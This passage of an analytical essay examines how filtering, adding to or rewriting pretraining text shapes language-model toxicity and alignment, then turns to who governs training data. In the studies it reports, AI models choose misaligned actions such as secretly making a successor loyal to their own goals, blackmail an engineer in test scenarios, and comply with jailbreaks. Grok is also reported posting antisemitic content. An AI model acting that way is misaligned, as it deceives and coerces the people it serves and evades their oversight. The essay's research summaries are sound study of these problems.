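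Selection could still reduce the bias. Resnik assumes that developers train on a huge, unsystematic sample of text, and allows that selected materials "may give rise to less bias". A smaller bias at the start also leaves less for post-training to correct. In the nurse example, "she" appears 84 percent of the time in one mix and 75 percent in the other. If post-training divides the odds of "she" by four, the first model ends at 57 percent and the second at 43 percent. The starting text matters more if developers can change a model only by a limited amount without damaging it.

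## What happens to a model when its training text is filtered, made more toxic or enriched?

Supporters of cleaner training text expect models trained on it to write less abuse, while opponents expect these models to lose useful knowledge. Researchers can test both predictions by training models on different text and comparing them.

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues found that methods for making models less toxic also made them worse at modelling text about minority groups or in their dialects. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues filtered toxic pages out of pretraining text, and the resulting models produced less toxic output. But Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that these models also became worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects.

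### Adding 4chan to a filtered corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues wanted to know how such models compare after developers have also tried to correct their behaviour. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each version received the same amount of ordinary text from C4, to which they added varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

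Before any correction, models trained on more 4chan text were generally more toxic. The researchers had each model continue 3,000 openings from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and the Perspective API scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. With 10 percent 4chan, the score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. The models also became better at classifying text as toxic or harmless. Their general knowledge didn't suffer, but they had little to begin with. They scored between 31 and 33 percent on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing would score 25 percent.

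The researchers then tried steering, which changes a model's internal state while it writes and leaves its parameters alone. To prepare for this, they fed the model toxic and harmless texts and recorded its activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds of text apart from these numbers. The probe supplies a direction, d, that points from harmless text toward toxic text. As the model writes, the program replaces an activation a with roughly

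a − s × d

where s is the strength of the steering. Li, Chen and colleagues did this in 30 of the model's attention heads, the components that relate each token to earlier ones.

Steering has side effects when the direction for toxicity overlaps with directions for other things. Suppose the cosine of the angle between the toxicity direction and a direction for medical language is 0.8. Moving an activation 10 units along the toxicity direction then also moves it 8 units along the medical one. If the cosine were 0.3, it would move only 3 units along the medical direction.

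Some overlap is unavoidable because a model has to represent more features than it has dimensions. In a miniature model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, geometry alone guarantees that at least one pair has a cosine, ignoring its sign, of at least

√((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) = 0.43.

The researchers found that features that were rare in this model's training data overlapped most with other features, and that the overlap shrank as they added examples. They suspected that toxicity is one of these rare features in a model trained on filtered text. In the real models, adding 25 percent 4chan data made the probes more accurate by about one percentage point on average, which fits the idea, but the difference is small.

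The effect on steering was much larger. In this table, "mixed" is the model with 10 percent 4chan, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text:

| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, mixed | RealToxicity, clean | RealToxicity, mixed | Loss, clean | Loss, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Written request to avoid toxic text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
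| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The mixed model started out more toxic than the clean one but ended up less toxic after every correction. However, strong steering nearly doubled its perplexity, from about 14 to 25, which is a serious drawback.

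It is fairer to compare settings that do similar damage, such as medium steering of the mixed model (a loss of 2.85) and strong steering of the clean one (2.88). At these settings, the mixed model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). This may be because the researchers trained the probes on ToxiGen texts. Training on preferred answers, a common form of post-training, provides stronger evidence, because it left the mixed model much less toxic than the clean one on both tests, with almost equal losses.

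When 4chan made up more than 10 percent of the training text, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the clean model. The researchers also attacked the models with text designed to make them comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 46 percent of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5 percent for the mixed one. This difference of 15 requests could be partly chance.

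These results support Goldberg's view that a model needs to learn abusive language, but they don't support training on the web as it is. Mendu and colleagues found that only about 4 percent of the raw Common Crawl pages they audited were toxic, so a developer who wants a corpus with 10 percent 4chan has to add it.

Steering can also have effects that a toxicity score doesn't measure. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four ways of reducing bias in trained models, two of which remove the part of an activation that lies along a bias direction. They measured bias with StereoSet, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped continuation of a sentence than to one that contradicts the stereotype. Across ten models, reducing one kind of bias often worsened another or made the model less coherent, which fits Resnik's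 comparison with squeezing a balloon.

### Rewriting harmful pages

Developers can also keep the information in a harmful page but present it differently. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to rate web pages for harm from 0 to 5. A language model rewrote pages rated 1 to 3 to explain the risks or give context. It turned pages rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. It then turned those dialogues into moral lessons in the style of educational websites.

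The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material. All the models then had the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and after it they refused nearly all of them. The differences appeared only after some further training on school mathematics problems. This has nothing to do with safety, but other researchers had found that such training can weaken a model's refusals. These are the shares of harmful requests that the models then complied with:

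| Pretraining text | Complied, percent |
|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8 |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8 |
| Pages rated 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6 |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0 |

Removing every page rated above 0 made the model slightly less safe, while adding new text made it much safer. The rewritten pages lowered the rate by 10.2 points, the refusals by 8.5 and the moral lessons by 5.1. Maini and colleagues report these figures but write that the moral lessons brought the largest gain. The moral lessons may have lowered the rate least because they were added last, when there was less left to improve.

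The filter in the second row is so strict that it drops even pages rated 1, many of which presumably discuss a sensitive subject responsibly. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on data with only the worst pages removed, which is closer to what developers usually want from a filter. The result is therefore a warning about removing whole subjects, and weaker evidence about the effects of removing only the most hateful pages.

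Rewriting can lose information too. One page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and says such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about a picture of people hanging from trees, and the parent explains that some people long ago did hurtful things. The opening of that conversation leaves out the date, the town and the souvenir trade. Someone who wants a model to know how people wrote and behaved in 1920 would prefer the original, perhaps with a note beside it.

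Maini and colleagues also inserted a special marker at random places in harmful pages, so that the model learned to predict the marker near harmful text. When the finished model writes, a program compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. Together with the other changes, this cut compliance to about 8 percent. When the researchers introduced the marker only in post-training, compliance was about 30 percent, so training on the marker apparently needed to start in pretraining.

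In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same materials and model size to study timing. They trained models on safe pages and added the rewritten pages and refusals from the start, after 20 percent of pretraining, after 60 percent, or never. With ordinary text generation, base models were safest when the new material was added after 20 or 60 percent, and least safe when it was never added. With the program that avoids the marker, adding it from the start worked best.

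This supports the finding that safe pages alone are not enough, but it isn't an independent replication, because several of the same researchers worked on both studies and reused the data. Models that started on the new material earlier also received more of it, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. But quantity alone can't explain the results, because the models that received the most were not always the safest.

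### Stories about well-behaved AI

Training text also includes science fiction, news reports and research papers that describe how AI systems behave. A base model continuing a passage about an AI assistant may draw on these descriptions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions affect how a model behaves by pretraining four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each.

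One version of the model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from text filtered with a list of terms, which flagged about 9 percent of the pretraining documents and removed most discussion of AI, including villains such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from the ordinary text with roughly 1 percent machine-written stories, articles and lectures added. These showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one version and behaving well for the other.

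The test questions describe a situation and offer two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the system's developers or users intend. In one question, an AI system is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to its own goals. The researchers wrote documents about situations resembling 2,671 of the questions, and kept another 1,503 questions, based on a textbook, out of this process. The base models chose the misaligned action this often:

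| Pretraining text | Questions with related documents, percent | Textbook questions, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Bad examples added | 51 | 40 |
| Good examples added | 9 | 6 |

The drop from 40 to 6 percent on the textbook questions matters most, because it shows that the model learned more than the answers to situations in the added documents. But the questions all have the same form, and a model that ignored their content would choose the misaligned action half the time. The 45 percent for ordinary text is close to that rate, so it is weak evidence that stories about evil machines make a model behave badly. The 9 percent is far below half, which is strong evidence that the good examples changed the model's answers.

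The effect shrank after post-training. When the prompt also asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time and the one with good examples 9 percent, a gap of 25 percentage points, down from 36. After post-training, the model with bad examples also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, much as the models trained on 4chan were easier to correct.

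With the good examples, average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so Tice and colleagues could do only one per version, and part of the drop may be chance.

### Why removing and adding have different effects

Adding good examples to a corpus raises the proportion of good to bad, but filtering may not, because filters often remove the good examples of a subject along with the bad. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 passages in which an AI system could gain something by deceiving people, and in 450 of them it does. A model that matched the corpus exactly would continue such a passage with deception 45 percent of the time. A filter that removes 90 percent of each kind leaves 45 passages with deception and 55 without, so the proportion is still 45 percent. But the model is now trained on fewer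 examples of such situations, and its continuations depend more on other text, such as stories about what people do when they are tempted.

Adding 4,000 passages in which the system stays honest changes the proportion to

450 / (1,000 + 4,000) = 9 percent.

A filter that recognised deception could do as well. If it removed 405 of the 450 deceptive passages and nothing else, the proportion would be 45 / 595, or 7.6 percent. Tice and colleagues' filter looked for text about AI, so it must also have removed many neutral or favourable passages. Their results show that adding good examples works better than removing text about AI. An accurate filter for bad conduct might do better, but it would be hard to build, for the same reasons that hate speech detectors are unreliable.

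Users will make harmful requests whatever the training text contains. A model trained on few such requests has to generalise from ordinary ones, which people usually answer by helping. Adding dialogues in which harmful requests are refused gives the model examples of a different answer, which deleting text cannot do. This would explain why Maini and colleagues' model complied more often when it was trained only on safe pages.

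Adding examples also makes the developer's values more explicit than filtering does. A developer who writes moral lessons has to decide what a good answer would be and why, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on which pages are abusive enough to delete.

### Tests on larger models

Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of good examples by adding them only in the last 1 percent of pretraining. Developers use the term midtraining for this kind of late training on documents, before post-training begins. It is far cheaper than pretraining a model again, so several groups have been able to test it on larger models.

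OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports mostly negative results. The researchers took a pretrained model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, and trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good examples and another on as many bad ones. A third copy received neither. All three were then trained to reason about mathematics, code and similar problems. None had safety training, which might have hidden the effect of the documents.

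On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models came out in the expected order, though closer together. On most tests that used realistic conversations, the models with good and bad examples behaved similarly. The model with good examples was less likely to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario, but the one with bad examples did better on questions about human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model with neither on every conversation test. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making the subject more prominent, however the AI systems in them behaved. In tests where the models carried out tasks such as coding, the three had about the same average scores.

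Anthropic got better results with documents about how its assistant should behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained experimental versions of Claude on stories about admirable AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, the text in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. In a test that gives the model a reason to blackmail an engineer, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. They report that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

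Their explanation is that earlier post-training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so when Claude had to act on its own with software tools, it fell back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI in such a story behaves. Misconduct was more common when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

But better post-training also reduced misconduct. In a different set of tests, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which an assistant passed up a chance to misbehave, and its rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the conversations also discussed its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A small set of conversations in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas reduced it to about 1 percent.

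Documents and example conversations can also shape a model in combination. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of a model on documents that gave different reasons for the same tastes in cheese. One set attributed a preference for cream cheese over Brie to valuing affordability, and the other attributed it to a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first preferred affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

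The same researchers tried this on misconduct in two models with 32 billion parameters. Training on both documents and example conversations cut the misconduct rate from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in the other, and neither method alone reduced it nearly as much. The documents mattered less when there were many example conversations. In the second model, training on enough conversations with written-out reasoning worked as well without the documents.

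Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a few contrary examples in later training can undo the effect of adding documents to a model's training text. They invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by a charter of fair rules or by lowest cost. They trained a model with 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of those assignments, or 2 percent, with ones that chose the cheapest crew over the charter's choice cut this to 13 percent.

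The 164 assignments were the only ones that distinguished between the two motives, and all of them favoured cost, which makes the result less surprising. The other 8,028 fitted both motives equally well. Still, real post-training data also contains mistakes and conflicting examples. The altered model endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

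When the example assignments followed the charter but never involved two of its seven clauses, the documents raised compliance with those two from 19 to 53 percent in the largest model and 26 to 37 percent in a smaller one. So the documents helped with rules that post-training didn't cover, but not reliably. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once and acknowledge that leading developers may have better methods.

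### Pretraining or post-training?

The experiments differ so much that their results don't conflict as directly as they may seem to:

| Study | Model size | Change to the text | What was scored | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Chen and colleagues | 1 billion | 4chan added | Toxicity of output | With and without |
| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Harmful pages removed, rewritten or turned into lessons | Compliance with harmful requests | With and without |
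| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion | The same materials, introduced at different times | Compliance with harmful requests | With and without |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Text about AI removed, or good or bad examples added | Choice between two actions | With and without |
| OpenAI | Similar to o4-mini | Good or bad examples added late | Questions, conversations and tasks | Reasoning only |
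| Li, Wichers and colleagues | Up to 32 billion | Documents on intended values added late | Preferences, and misconduct in tasks | Yes |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude models, size not public | Constitution documents and stories added late | Misconduct in tasks | Yes |
| Baines and colleagues | Up to 110 billion | Documents on a motive added late | Choice of crew | Yes |

Only the studies of small models varied the amount of abusive or harmful text. The larger models all received documents about AI conduct, so we can't tell from those results whether a leading model would benefit from more or less 4chan text.

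It is also unclear how the 10 percent figure would apply to a larger corpus. In Li, Chen and colleagues' experiment, 10 percent was about 2.2 billion tokens. If hateful and violent pages make up 0.3 percent of a filtered corpus, as Mendu and colleagues estimated, a six-trillion-token corpus already contains about 18 billion tokens of them. A model that needs a certain number of such examples would have plenty even after strict filtering, but one that needs a certain share would have too few. An experiment that varied the size of the corpus and the share of abuse separately could show whether the number or the share matters.

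The experiments at OpenAI and Anthropic are the most relevant to how leading models behave, and the contrast between their results may come from the training that followed the documents. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, while Anthropic's models also learned from example conversations. Li, Wichers and colleagues' results suggest that documents have a much larger effect when such examples follow. The documents also differed, with OpenAI using stories about AI systems in general and Anthropic describing the character and values of a particular assistant. Anthropic now trains Claude with a combination of documents, example conversations and reinforcement learning.

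Post-training seems to override earlier training text where it includes clear examples, while the earlier text matters more in situations post-training doesn't cover. This partly supports Goldberg's preference for dealing with a model's conduct after pretraining. But post-training has drawbacks. For example, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that it made models from several families worse at predicting what people do.

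The choice also depends on who controls the model afterwards. A company that runs its own assistant can test it and repeat the post-training when something goes wrong. If the company publishes the model for anyone to download, other people may train it further and unintentionally weaken its refusals, as happened when Maini and colleagues trained their models on mathematics problems. After that training, their model pretrained on rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons still complied with a fifth of harmful requests, though this was about half the rate of the model pretrained on unchanged text.

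## Who should decide what goes in, and how?

If developers can change a model's conduct by adding stories and lessons to its training text, the values of whoever writes them may reach everyone who uses the model. Goldberg raised this worry in 2021. He called the outlook of Bender and colleagues North American and left-leaning, and described the question of who decides which slurs and behaviours to avoid as "a huge political issue on its own".

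A commenter, jvasilakes, thought he was applying a double standard. Many papers assume that bigger language models are better, and nobody asks their authors to declare a one-sided view, while people who challenge the prevailing view have to label theirs as political. This is a fair complaint about how researchers treat one another, but it doesn't tell us who should decide what goes into the training data.

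Rogers thinks the objection counts only against imposing one set of values on everyone, a danger that is greatest when a widely used commercial system is built on data choices its users can't see. Societies also differ in whom they discriminate against. In the United States, prejudice about skin tone concerns race, while in India skin tone stands in for ethnicity, caste and class. A filter designed around American racism could miss a lot of abusive text from India.

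Rogers wants developers to document their choices and suggests they could announce data policies and revise them, perhaps democratically, as users' preferences change. Companies would then compete to serve each community well. That seems plausible for a community with many paying customers, but less so for a small group that other users dislike, because following users' preferences might leave that group worse off.

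### Developers and owners

Companies now make most of these decisions and describe them only briefly in public. OpenAI writes in its summary for GPT-5.5 that it trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, "curated and filtered for quality and safety". SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, uses the same phrase about Grok 4.6. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceXAI, wanted Grok to avoid anything "woke", so the two companies may well mean different things by the phrase. Meta mentions that labels on its data might show sentiment, topic, safety or relevance, but readers can't tell from this what happens to a page labelled unsafe.

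There is a good case for leaving the choice to developers, who have the text, can test how a change affects a model, and are responsible for what their assistant writes. Users who dislike one company's choices can also try another company's model. But few companies can afford to train a leading model, and users can't compare choices they can't see. One owner may also be able to set the policy for a model that millions of people use.

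Musk announced such a policy in June 2025. According to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025), he planned to have Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then to retrain Grok on the result. He also asked the public for "divisive facts", meaning statements that are politically incorrect but true.

He described the method that September. According to Fortune (2025), Grok would look at a source such as a Wikipedia page, decide what was true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrite the page accordingly. Telecomlive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* reports that he had the same plan for books, PDFs and websites.

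Musk presented this as a matter of accuracy, and correcting false statements is a good aim. But asking for divisive facts means choosing among true statements by their political effect. An article with no errors can also mislead if it describes every crime by members of one group and none by anyone else. The model used to judge the old text was also trained on it, so it may repeat the same mistakes.

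Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Musk launched on 27 October 2025, was the most visible result. He had asked the company to have Grok review Wikipedia's top million articles, according to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO). By mid-January 2026 the site had more than six million entries. *What did Elon change?* (2025), a study based on a nearly complete copy of the site, found that pages on elected officials and controversial topics differed more from their Wikipedia versions than other pages did. In a random sample, Grok had concentrated its rewriting on Wikipedia's best articles, especially biographies and pages on politics, society and history, and apparently not on neglected pages with obvious errors.

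Grokipedia stopped updating in April 2026, according to Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026). It was accepting edits again by 1 October, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (IT之家, 2026). Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, found many errors but thought it was good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet.

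It is unclear whether Grok has learned from the rewritten text. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists "data generated internally" among the pretraining sources, which may or may not include rewritten pages. Even all of Grokipedia would be a small part of the training data. Six million articles of 5,000 tokens each, a generous guess, make 30 billion tokens, or 0.3 percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus. Developers can repeat such text many times, but an encyclopedia is still much smaller than the entire corpus of human knowledge.

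Musk more recently planned to train Grok 5 on a different source, all the data that SpaceX has produced in 25 years, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese article on the model. Grok 5 had still not appeared in early December 2026. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* reports that he told SpaceX employees Grok would learn from their work and called them its "parents". Choosing this data means choosing rocket engineers, an unusual group of speakers, as a source of the model's training discourse.

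An owner can change a model's politics through its instructions, without rewriting its training text. In July 2025, Grok's owner instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Czopek thinks Grok's training probably contributed too. Rules that cover only training data would miss changes to a model's instructions.

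### States

Governments can force a company to change its practices, which users usually can't, but not all government rules cover training text.

| Rule | What it governs | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| China's measures and standards | Training data and outputs | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China |
| US order on "woke AI" | Outputs | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies |
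| EU summary of training content | Disclosure about data | Providers of general-purpose models |
| EU data rule for high-risk systems | Training and test data | Providers of systems in areas such as hiring and credit |
| California's AB 2013 | Disclosure about data | Developers of generative AI available in California |

China goes furthest. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to use lawful sources, to make training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse, and to take steps against discrimination when they select it. Services must also uphold "core socialist values".

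In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee set numerical thresholds for these duties in a technical document, TC260-003. A provider must check a sample from each source and may not use the source if more than 5 percent of it is illegal or "unhealthy" information. People must also read at least 4,000 random items from the whole corpus, and 96 percent must pass. Separate tests cover the finished model's answers. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

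The document's list of risks includes both ethnic discrimination and incitement to subvert state power, so a page that insults a minority and a page that calls for a new system of government can count toward the same 5 percent. A reader may well agree with counting the first page but not the second.

Whether a source passes the threshold also depends on how the provider measures bad pages and defines a source. The earlier detector, with its 4 percent false-alarm rate, would flag 5 percent of the pages in a source where only 1.3 percent were bad. A provider who didn't correct for such errors would reject sources that are well within the limit. Now suppose 8 percent of a forum's pages are bad, compared with 1 percent for a news site of the same size. The forum fails if the provider counts them separately, but if one company owns both and the provider treats them as a single source, the average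 is 4.5 percent and both pass.

The United States took a different approach in President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they should not favour what the order calls ideological dogmas. Its main example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and explained what documentation to request from vendors.

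The order covers models' outputs but not their training data. Under it, developers should not "intentionally" encode partisan judgements in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A slant picked up from ordinary web text is not obviously intentional. The open corpora that Ceron and colleagues studied contained about twice as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents. A developer who left that ratio alone might comply more easily than one who adjusted it, because the adjustment would be deliberate. The order thus seems to treat the unaltered corpus as neutral, even though the choice of sources and filters already affects the corpus's political balance.

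Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the size and kinds of data, the most heavily scraped web domains, and the measures taken against illegal content, but it doesn't specify which lawful text to use. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard finds that the questions about sources reveal real differences between providers, while the size bands often group very different models together. The top band for text includes everything from 10 trillion tokens up.

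Article 10 does govern the data, but only for high-risk systems. Their training sets must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, with statistical properties suited to the people the system will affect. So a developer, like the corpus linguists, must first say which population matters. The article also requires a check for biases that could lead to discrimination, which is important because a corpus could perfectly represent a prejudiced population. An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system, so the rule doesn't cover most of the models discussed so far. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

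California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. This is close to requiring them to disclose whether they selected the data by values. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

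xAI sued to block even this modest law in December 2025, arguing that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also claims that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, according to Sokhansanj's *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026). In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had relied on generalisations and hypotheticals, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeals court heard the company on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. A brief opposing xAI, summarised in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that large technology companies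 control what the public can learn about AI systems and that disclosure would help people make informed choices.

The best argument for letting states decide is that they can protect people who have no bargaining power with a technology company, and that voters can vote out a government whose rules they dislike, though neither holds everywhere. A government that controls the training text can remove criticism of itself, and an elected one may share the majority's prejudices. Disclosure laws carry the least risk because they leave the choice of text to others, but for the same reason they don't settle whose values should prevail.

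### Communities and the public

The largest attempt to let speakers choose pretraining text was ROOTS, a corpus of 1.6 terabytes in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience, an open collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, built it and used it to train the model BLOOM in 2022. Laurençon and colleagues (2022) report that 62 percent of the corpus came from sources participants had selected and documented. The rest came from a web crawl, and fluent speakers helped set the filters for each language.

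BigScience began with some of the world's most widely spoken languages, and any three fluent participants could add another if they agreed to choose its sources and guide its processing. The resulting corpus, ROOTS, includes Basque but not German, which has about a hundred times as many speakers. Letting participants decide was sensible for a volunteer project, but they didn't necessarily represent other speakers of their languages. Researchers with time to volunteer are probably not typical of Basque speakers, just as Reddit users are not typical of Americans.

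National corpora often depend on rules developed elsewhere. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025) built an Arabic corpus from Common Crawl. They blocked pages by web address, then applied quality rules from C4, FineWeb and another English-language project, partly reordered. To test the filtering, they trained 1.23-billion-parameter models on 25 billion tokens from each of four stages. The average scores were 33.61 percent with no filtering, 34.00 after the first rules, 33.65 after all the rules, and 34.03 after removing near-copies.

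These differences are tiny, and one step lowered the score. Arabic speakers could therefore choose among such versions with little loss in test performance. That makes control over the corpus more valuable, because they could decide on other grounds, such as which dialects or countries each version keeps.

Other projects adapt a foreign model. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, started from a base model by the American company NVIDIA and continued its pretraining on text in English and eight Indian languages. They also added 32,000 entries to its vocabulary because the original vocabulary split Indian words into many fragments. This cut the average number of tokens per word from 3.55 to 2.18, which makes the model cheaper to use in those languages. But the developers chose only the last part of the model's training text and inherited whatever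 the base model had learned from the rest.

Later training partly undid their work. Reinforcement learning improved the model's mathematics and science, but the rewards didn't require answers in the user's language. On questions about passages in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7 to 91.7 percent. A separate reward for answering in the right language fixed this in an experimental version that the company didn't release. A community that controls the corpus but not the rewards can therefore end up with a model that doesn't reply in the community's language, even though it can read it.

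Ordinary citizens have had more influence on post-training than on pretraining. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They used Polis, a platform that groups people by how they vote and looks for statements that all the groups support. Anthropic then used the resulting rules to post-train an experimental model. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than a thousand people in various countries how its models should behave and changed some of its written rules as a result, but neither this exercise nor Anthropic's changed the pretraining text.

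One practical reason is that a citizen can judge a chatbot's answer in a minute, but nobody can read a trillion tokens. A panel could still make some of the value judgements that an audit leaves open. It could look at a few hundred sampled pages and say how many harmless pages it would give up to remove one hateful page. Engineers could then use that number in the earlier formula to calculate how high a detector's confidence must be before they delete a page.

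### An assistant for a divided country

None of these groups has an undisputed claim to decide, so some philosophers and researchers have proposed principles for choosing when people disagree. In a hypothetical country of ten million people, 6 percent belong to a minority, and the government wants an assistant in the national language for schools and tax offices. Of the web pages in that language that mention the minority, 70 percent are hostile, 27 percent are neutral, and 3 percent are by its members.

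*Public justification.* People who call an algorithm biased in a law, a guideline or a protest are making a moral demand on others, usually to repair it or limit its use. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that such a demand is acceptable only if no one could reasonably disagree with it, because otherwise it imposes one person's will on another. The paper counts disagreement as reasonable only if both sides reason flawlessly, have equally good evidence and are adequately motivated by morality.

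The paper's main example is a program that detects a diabetic eye disease. Trained staff find 90 percent of serious cases. The program finds 97 percent in one ethnic group and 100 percent in everyone else. Strict egalitarians object to the gap, but it is acceptable to people who think justice requires only an adequate standard for everyone, since every group does better than before. Public bodies therefore shouldn't call the program biased. If it found only 89 percent in the first group, it would fall below the existing standard of care and be objectionable under all the main theories of justice.

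By the same reasoning, an assistant would be unacceptable if it misread more of the minority's tax letters than the clerks it replaces. The reasoning would probably also support a demand that the assistant stop repeating an invented story about the minority poisoning wells. Beliefs that people hold only because they lack evidence don't count as reasonable disagreement, even if most of the country shares them. The reasoning would not support a demand to match every hostile page with a friendly one, because well-informed people can disagree about how favourably a public assistant should portray anyone.

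So the principle justifies a minimum and leaves the developer free to reach it through filtering, added text or post-training. It applies less well to contempt than to error, because the paper defines bias by differences in predictive accuracy, and an assistant could be accurate about every member of the minority while describing them all with disdain. The paper also doesn't apply the requirement to a chief executive who decides that the company's own algorithm is too biased to use. That exemption makes sense for an ordinary product, but it would be odd to hold a critic to the high standard and exempt a company that supplies a whole country's schools.

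Somebody also has to judge which disagreements are reasonable. If the courts and ministries in this country share the majority's hostility, they may judge the minority's complaints unreasonable.

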